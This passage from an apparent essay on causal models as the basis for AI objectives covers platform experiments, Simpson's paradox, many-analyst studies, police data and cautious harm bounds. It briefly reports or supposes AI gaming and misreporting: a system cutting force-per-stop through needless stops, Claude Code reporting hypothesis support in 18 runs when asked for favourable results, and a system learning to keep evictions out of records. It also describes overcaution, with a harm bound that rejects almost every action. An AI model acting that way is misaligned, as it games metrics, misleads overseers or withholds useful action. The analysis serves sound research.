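A threshold of 6 or 7 looks best in the trial. But when the threshold applies to everyone's feed, 5 is best, because a reworded post still scores 5 and gets caught. In performative prediction, 5 is called the performatively optimal threshold.

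Retraining on new data would not settle there. Starting from a threshold of 7, the platform sees hostile posts scoring just under 7 and lowers the threshold. The writers reword their posts to score just under the new one, and this repeats until the threshold reaches 5. Rewording then no longer helps, so the writers go back to posts that score 8, and a threshold of 7 again looks perfect on the newest data. No threshold in this example is performatively stable, so a platform that always retrained on its latest data would keep repeating this cycle.

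Writers could instead actually become more civil, and then the trial would understate the benefit. Stray and colleagues hope for this, since politicians and journalists also tailor their writing to the algorithm. Which change is more common probably depends on whether writers find it easier to change their tone or their vocabulary. A score based on insults encourages rewording more than one based on how readers on both sides react, but organised groups can fake reactions too.

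### Clusters, holdouts and market models

One remedy for interference, already part of the French study, is to randomise whole groups of people who affect one another. David Holtz and colleagues tested how much this matters on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. They tried the same fee change in two ways at once, randomising individual listings in one part of the market and clusters of similar listings in the other. At least about a fifth of the effect measured by randomising individual listings came from interference, because some guests booked a rival in the control group when a listing got more expensive.

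Clusters are harder to define on a social network because friendships cross any boundary, and using them makes estimates less precise. If people come in communities of m and a share ρ of the variation in an outcome lies between communities, a study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 43,000 people in a simple two-group comparison with one survey each. With communities of 1,000 and a ρ of just 0.01, it takes about 470,000. Stray and colleagues needed far fewer people, partly because they compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, but a clustered version of their study would still need far more people than researchers can recruit through survey companies, so the platform would have to run it. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research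 centre, notes that platforms rarely agree to collaborate on such experiments.

Slow effects are easier to measure if the platform is willing to wait. A long holdout keeps a random group of users on the old version for months or years after everyone else has changed. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018), Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nick Riabov report a similar experiment at the music service Pandora, which gave almost 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to advertisements as a one-month experiment would have suggested. A six-month feed experiment may likewise capture effects that a one-week one would miss.

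A holdout does not solve the interference problem, because the people held back still read posts by writers who have adapted to the new ranker and talk to friends who use it. The comparison therefore measures the new feed's effect on a person in a society that has already changed, without measuring how much the society changed. To measure that, a platform would need to hold back whole communities or countries, and there are few of those to randomise.

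When there is only one market, researchers can try to model what connects people. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, by Evan Munro and colleagues (2021), does this for cases where people affect one another only through prices. The experiment randomises individuals as usual, but also varies prices slightly to learn how supply and demand respond. Researchers can then calculate the effect of treating everybody. In the job example, a model that included the number of vacancies would have predicted that helping all 100 people gains nothing.

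The method assumes that prices are observed and that effects spread between people only through them. That may be reasonable for food or taxi rides. On a social media platform, no price carries hostility from one user to another, so a modeller has to decide what does, such as the posts people share, the accounts they follow or the incentives of writers. The available experiments are consistent with several answers, which can lead to different predictions about the effect of changing everyone's feed.

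## Disagreement over which causal model is correct

Causal models that fit the same undisputed data can imply opposite actions for an AI system, even when its objective is simple.

### One table, two best policies

Suppose a city council has two programmes for tenants behind with the rent, and wants an AI system to choose the one that keeps more people in their homes. Programme A gives each tenant an adviser, and programme B negotiates a repayment plan with the landlord. The council's records show how many tenants still had their homes a year later.

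| Debt on file | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All tenants | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The story is invented, but the counts come from a real comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses that comparison to explain confounding. A does better in both groups but worse overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In the medical case, doctors gave treatment A to 77% of patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and to 24% of those with small ones.

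Something similar may have happened at the council. Suppose it measured each debt when the tenant applied, and caseworkers sent most people with large debts to A. Debt then confounds the comparison, so the system should weight the success rate in each debt group by the group's size, as the court could with age:

A: (357/700)(81/87) + (343/700)(192/263) = 83%

B: (357/700)(234/270) + (343/700)(55/80) = 78%.

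Now suppose the council assigned the programmes by lottery and measured the debts six months later. B left 270 of its 350 tenants with small debts, while A left only 87. Reducing debt is part of how B works, so comparing tenants with similar debts would hide much of its benefit. The system should instead compare the overall rates. B keeps 83% of tenants in their homes and A keeps 78%. Both stories have the same objective and data, but the best policy is different.

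*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a rule, the back-door criterion, for choosing which comparison to make. With a single grouping variable, the analyst should compare people within groups if the action does not affect the grouping and the grouping blocks every non-causal route between the action and the outcome.

Knowing when the council measured the debts is therefore not always enough to decide whether to compare the totals or the separate debt groups. Suppose one office offers only programme A and classes a quarter of debts as small, while another offers only programme B and classes about three quarters as small. If the actual debts are alike at both offices, comparing the totals gives the right answer and comparing within groups gives a misleading one, even though clerks recorded the debt category before anyone joined a programme. Pearl shows that causal graphs with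 these different structures can produce exactly the same data, so researchers cannot tell which graph is correct by running statistical tests on the table's data.

Adjusting for more variables can reverse the answer again. In Pearl's example, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, lower grades once the analyst compares students of the same age, and higher grades again once the analyst also adjusts for parents' income. A new lottery would settle the council's problem, but for many social questions nobody can run one, so designers have to rely on researchers' judgement.

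### Many analysts, one data set

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, measured how much such judgements differ. They gave 73 teams the same survey data, covering 31 countries, and asked them to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams reported results from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter showed a significant fall in support, and 17% showed a significant rise.

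The teams reached 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues also catalogued 107 choices the teams had made, such as which countries to include. These choices explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most 1.2%. In a later reanalysis, however, Borjas and Breznau found that researchers' views on immigration were related to the models they chose and the results they reported.

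Some of these choices amount to choosing a causal graph. Analysts should adjust for unemployment if they think it affects both immigration and support for benefits. If they think instead that immigration changes unemployment, which then changes that support, they should not adjust for it when estimating the total effect. The teams did not have to draw graphs, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the disagreement was about causes.

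Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses, because they could combine different measures of immigration with six measures of support. Most of the estimates were also close to zero, and much of the variation was among models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, estimate that 11.2% of the variation was between teams. They agree that more precise questions might reduce the disagreement, but say nobody yet knows by how much.

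AI analysts make it easier to test whether different analyses of the same data agree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified exactly which quantity to estimate in each of three data sets and ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses. The rest reached conflicting conclusions, and in one data set they disagreed about the direction of the effect. Specifying the quantity precisely was not enough to produce agreement, at least with these models, which are now about a year old.

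In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the immigration task with two newer AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, running each 20 times. The estimates were mostly close to the human teams'. Claude Code concluded in 2 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in 3. When the instructions asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Codex reported support in 5 runs and Claude Code in 18, although Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. In most of those 18 runs, Claude Code had not written down beforehand what would count as support.

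This matters for anyone who lets an AI system build the causal model behind its own objective. The designer should at least decide in advance how the results will determine the model. Running the system many times would reveal some of the uncertainty, but agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is right. For example, Claude Code's main analysis usually put two measures of immigration into the same model, which none of the 20 human teams in the comparison did. Review by other AI systems may not help much either. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that such review left differences between AI analysts in place, and that the convergence that did occur seemed to come from copying exemplar papers.

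### Force in police records

One dispute over police violence concerns people who are missing from the data. The economist Roland Fryer compared police encounters in similar circumstances, found little racial difference in the use of force, and concluded that discrimination in force was negligible. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, 2020) reply that police records leave out people whom officers saw but did not investigate. If officers discriminate in whom they stop, comparing the people who were stopped gives a biased estimate.

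Suppose officers meet 200 minority civilians and 200 white civilians in the same circumstances. Half of each group are in serious situations, where officers stop everyone. The rest are in minor situations, where officers stop only the minority civilians.

| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in serious situations | 100, with force in 30 | 100, with force in 20 |
| Stops in minor situations | 100, with force in 10 | None |
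| Force per recorded stop | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Force per encounter | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Officers use force twice as often against minority civilians, but the records show the same rate for both groups. This is because officers make extra stops of minority civilians that rarely end in force, which lowers the minority rate. An AI system with the objective of reducing force per stop could exploit this. If it sent officers to make another 100 needless stops of minority civilians, none ending in force, the minority rate would fall to 13%, but officers would still use force against just as many people.

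Knox and colleagues calculate limits on the effect of race on police use of force, given an assumed level of discrimination in stops. At plausible levels, they find a substantial racial disparity in force. But Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, point out that attributing this disparity to discrimination also requires assuming that all encounters in the same patrol context are equally likely to involve a minority civilian. Suppose the officers who are quickest to use force also patrol the blocks where more minority civilians live. Minority civilians would then experience more force even if every officer treated everyone alike.

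Leavitt and colleagues applied their method to New York's stop records from 2003 to 2013. Small departures from this assumption were enough to undo the conclusion that officers discriminate in their use of force. The racial make-up of each neighbourhood limits how large the departures can be, but in most patrol areas they could still be large enough to undo the conclusion. Leavitt and colleagues stress that they have shown what would follow from such departures, not that the departures occur.

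An AI system that assigns patrols would need the correct explanation of the disparity. New patrol routes could reduce the disparity if it comes from where the most forceful officers work, but if officers treat people differently in the same situation, new routes would mostly change which residents those officers meet.

### Whether race and sex can be causes

These analyses ask how an encounter would have gone if the civilian had been of another race. In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that causal models misrepresent what categories like race and sex are. A structural causal model treats each equation as separate from the rest, so a graph with an arrow from sex to occupation implies that sex is a trait that would keep its meaning even if it no longer influenced what work people do or how others treat them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann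 think that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

As a rough comparison, being allowed to move diagonally in chess is part of what makes a piece a bishop, not an effect of being one. If the rule changed, it would make little sense to say that the bishop was the same but had different effects.

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A causal analysis might treat the choice of department as an effect of sex and look for a direct effect of sex on admission. But if teachers and parents steered girls away from engineering, and this was part of what being a girl meant at the time, it is unclear what the male version of a particular woman would be like or which department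 he would choose, and counterfactual fairness can't be applied without knowing this.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not think a counterfactual test can settle what makes a group's treatment unfair, so they want people to argue about that directly. They do not deny that discrimination exists.

One reply, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011, is to study what the decision-maker perceives. This fits experiments in which employers receive the same CV under different names, since the researcher makes a clear change at a definite time. But like swapping "he" for "she" in a chatbot's prompt, these experiments test only the direct effect of the perceived trait on the decision, and many people mean more than that by discrimination. A name can suggest class or age as well as race, so the researcher still has to decide which names make a fair comparison.

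Leavitt and colleagues accept that a society's history produces its racial categories, and they do not imagine changing anyone's race. Their unit of analysis is a position in an officer's patrol, such as the third encounter of the day, which a different civilian could have occupied. The two civilians may differ in dress or behaviour, as long as the differences would not change whether the officer stops them. This makes the comparison clearer, but someone who thinks officers read the same behaviour differently in people of different races could still dispute which encounters count as alike. Leavitt and colleagues do not settle that dispute, and argue that the gaps in police data cause the same problems whichever comparison one prefers.

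A designer can also avoid treating race as a cause. The objective could be to reduce the number of times police use force against each group, and policies would be compared by those numbers. The policy is then the cause, and race only determines which group a person is counted in. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is therefore a serious problem for counterfactual and path-specific fairness, but much less of one for interventional objectives that compare how groups fare. Comparing groups this way would not show whether a particular officer discriminated, which a court might need to know.

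### Making a variable refer to the right thing

People can agree on a causal graph and still find that one of its variables does not refer to what they care about. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen to a system that learns what harm is from records of it. In one theory, the variable H is 1 when harm occurs, while in a rival theory it is 1 when someone records that harm has occurred.

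Suppose the council's AI system initially gives equal probability to two theories of what it should prevent: "the tenant lost the home" and "the file shows that the tenant lost the home". As long as the clerks record every eviction, both theories predict the same data, so the probabilities stay equal even after a million cases. If a clerk then misses an eviction, the data favour the theory about the file, and the system moves towards the wrong interpretation, under which keeping evictions out of the file is as good as preventing them.

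Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both theories in use and avoiding anything that either counts as harmful. If the theory about real harm treats tampering with the records as harmful, the system could avoid a first act of tampering. But this argument covers only the period before the records first go wrong, and council files contain mistakes from the start. The problem is worse for variables such as trust or welfare, because a welfare index can't be checked the way an inspector can visit a flat to see whether the tenant still lives there.

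### Fairness under several models at once

If nobody can establish which model is right, a system could try to behave acceptably under all of them. Chris Russell, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed this for counterfactual fairness in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). Their method trains a predictor for accuracy and penalizes it for each causal model under which changing a person's race would change the prediction by more than a chosen tolerance.

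Suppose a student from a disadvantaged group scored 60 on an admissions test. Under one causal model, the same student would have scored 65 in the other group, and under another, 75. If the college tolerates a difference of up to 5 points, it can satisfy both models by adding 10 points to the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group, because 70 is within 5 points of both 65 and 75.

If we add a third model, under which the student would have scored 100, no bonus can satisfy all three. The best bonus brings the score to 82.5, which is still 17.5 points from each extreme, so the college would also have to shrink every difference between scores to two sevenths of its size. As the models disagree more, the test counts for less and admissions become more like a lottery, so the method works best when the models are fairly similar. It also gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the models,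 since one extreme model can determine the result.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues apply a similar idea to harm. Their system keeps a list of theories, each a probabilistic model of how the data arise, and updates the probability of each one as evidence comes in. Before acting, it checks the bound

P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory) among the plausible theories,

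and rejects the action if the right-hand side is above a limit. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by probability. A theory qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and an action has a 1%, 4% and 30% chance of causing harm under them, respectively. If α is 0.2, the third theory does not qualify, because it would need a probability of at least 20%, and the bound is 4%. If α is 0.05, all three qualify and the bound is 30%.

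Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. If each of the three theories started with a probability of one third and the designers want the bound to hold with at least 95% probability, α must be below about 0.017. The system must then assume a 30% chance of harm.

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list with a starting probability above zero. This is hard to believe for a social system, because people keep inventing responses that no modeller has anticipated. A longer list makes the assumption more credible but leaves less starting probability for each theory. This requires a smaller α, which lets more theories qualify and usually raises the bound.

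The method is likely to make a system too cautious to act. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simple game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the system rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged the theories' predictions. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the problems they have not solved.

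A cautious system also can't choose between the council's programmes. If the council measured debts before the programmes began, about 17% of tenants lose their homes under A and 22% under B. If it assigned programmes by lottery and measured debts afterwards, the figures are about 22% under A and 17% under B. The most cautious figure is therefore 22% for both programmes, so both fail a limit of 20% and pass a limit of 25%. If the system rejects both and does nothing, more tenants may lose their homes than under either programme, so the designers need to apply the same test to inaction.

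The method accepts any definition of harm that gives a yes-or-no answer, including a counterfactual one. For bail, however, no experiment can narrow the range of 0 to 6 people harmed in every 42, so if the list covers the whole range and α is small enough, the court has to assume that 6 are harmed.

### Models that AI systems have learned

A capable AI system may already have a better causal model than its designers could write. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that performs well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The better the agent performs, the more accurate the model must be. The designers might then be able to state an objective in terms of the agent's model.

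The result is less applicable to social systems, because no one has tested an agent under a large range of changes to a court or a housing market. The theorem's model also covers only the effects of interventions, so it would not determine the value of a counterfactual objective.

Designers would also need to know what the agent's model contains. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* shows that they may learn little about it by watching the agent. In one example, a medical AI system has correctly learned that 40% of patients do well on a first treatment and 60% on a second. It is about to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two world models fit everything the system has done and seen. Under one, the success rates for these new patients are 20% and 80%, so the system would keep preferring the second treatment. Under the other,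 they are 80% and 40%, so it would switch to the first.

Behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, mainly when the new situation was already common in the system's past experience. If observers know that something has changed but not how, they cannot rule out anything. The paper also proves that behaviour alone never reveals whether a system expects its decision to have a different outcome if the same person belonged to another group. An auditor checking a system's own model for counterfactual fairness would therefore need another method, such as studying the system's internal workings. Even a perfect reading of the model would show only what the system believes, which could be wrong.

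### What deliberation can settle

Another proposal is to let the people affected choose the causal model through public deliberation. They often know things that the records leave out. Tenants could tell the council when clerks recorded their debts, and arrestees could explain how detention leads people to lose their jobs. The people affected also have the best claim to decide which outcomes count and how much risk of a wrong model is acceptable.

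Discussion is less likely to produce agreement on the facts. In the immigration study, a random half of the teams discussed the question online before running their analyses. This and the study's other assigned conditions together accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the estimates. All the teams could revise their preferred models after seeing the others' results, but none did. The discussions were not designed to reach a consensus, and ordinary citizens might be more willing than researchers to change their minds. Still, a vote on whether debt is a cause or an effect of the programmes would not determine whether the chosen programme works.

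The council would do better to deliberate about what it wants and run a trial to find out which programme achieves it. If it assigned 500 tenants to each programme at random, the programme with the better results would really be the better one about 97% of the time. The trial would result in about 25 more lost homes than giving everyone the better programme from the start. Choosing the wrong programme would result in about 50 more lost homes per 1,000 tenants every year.
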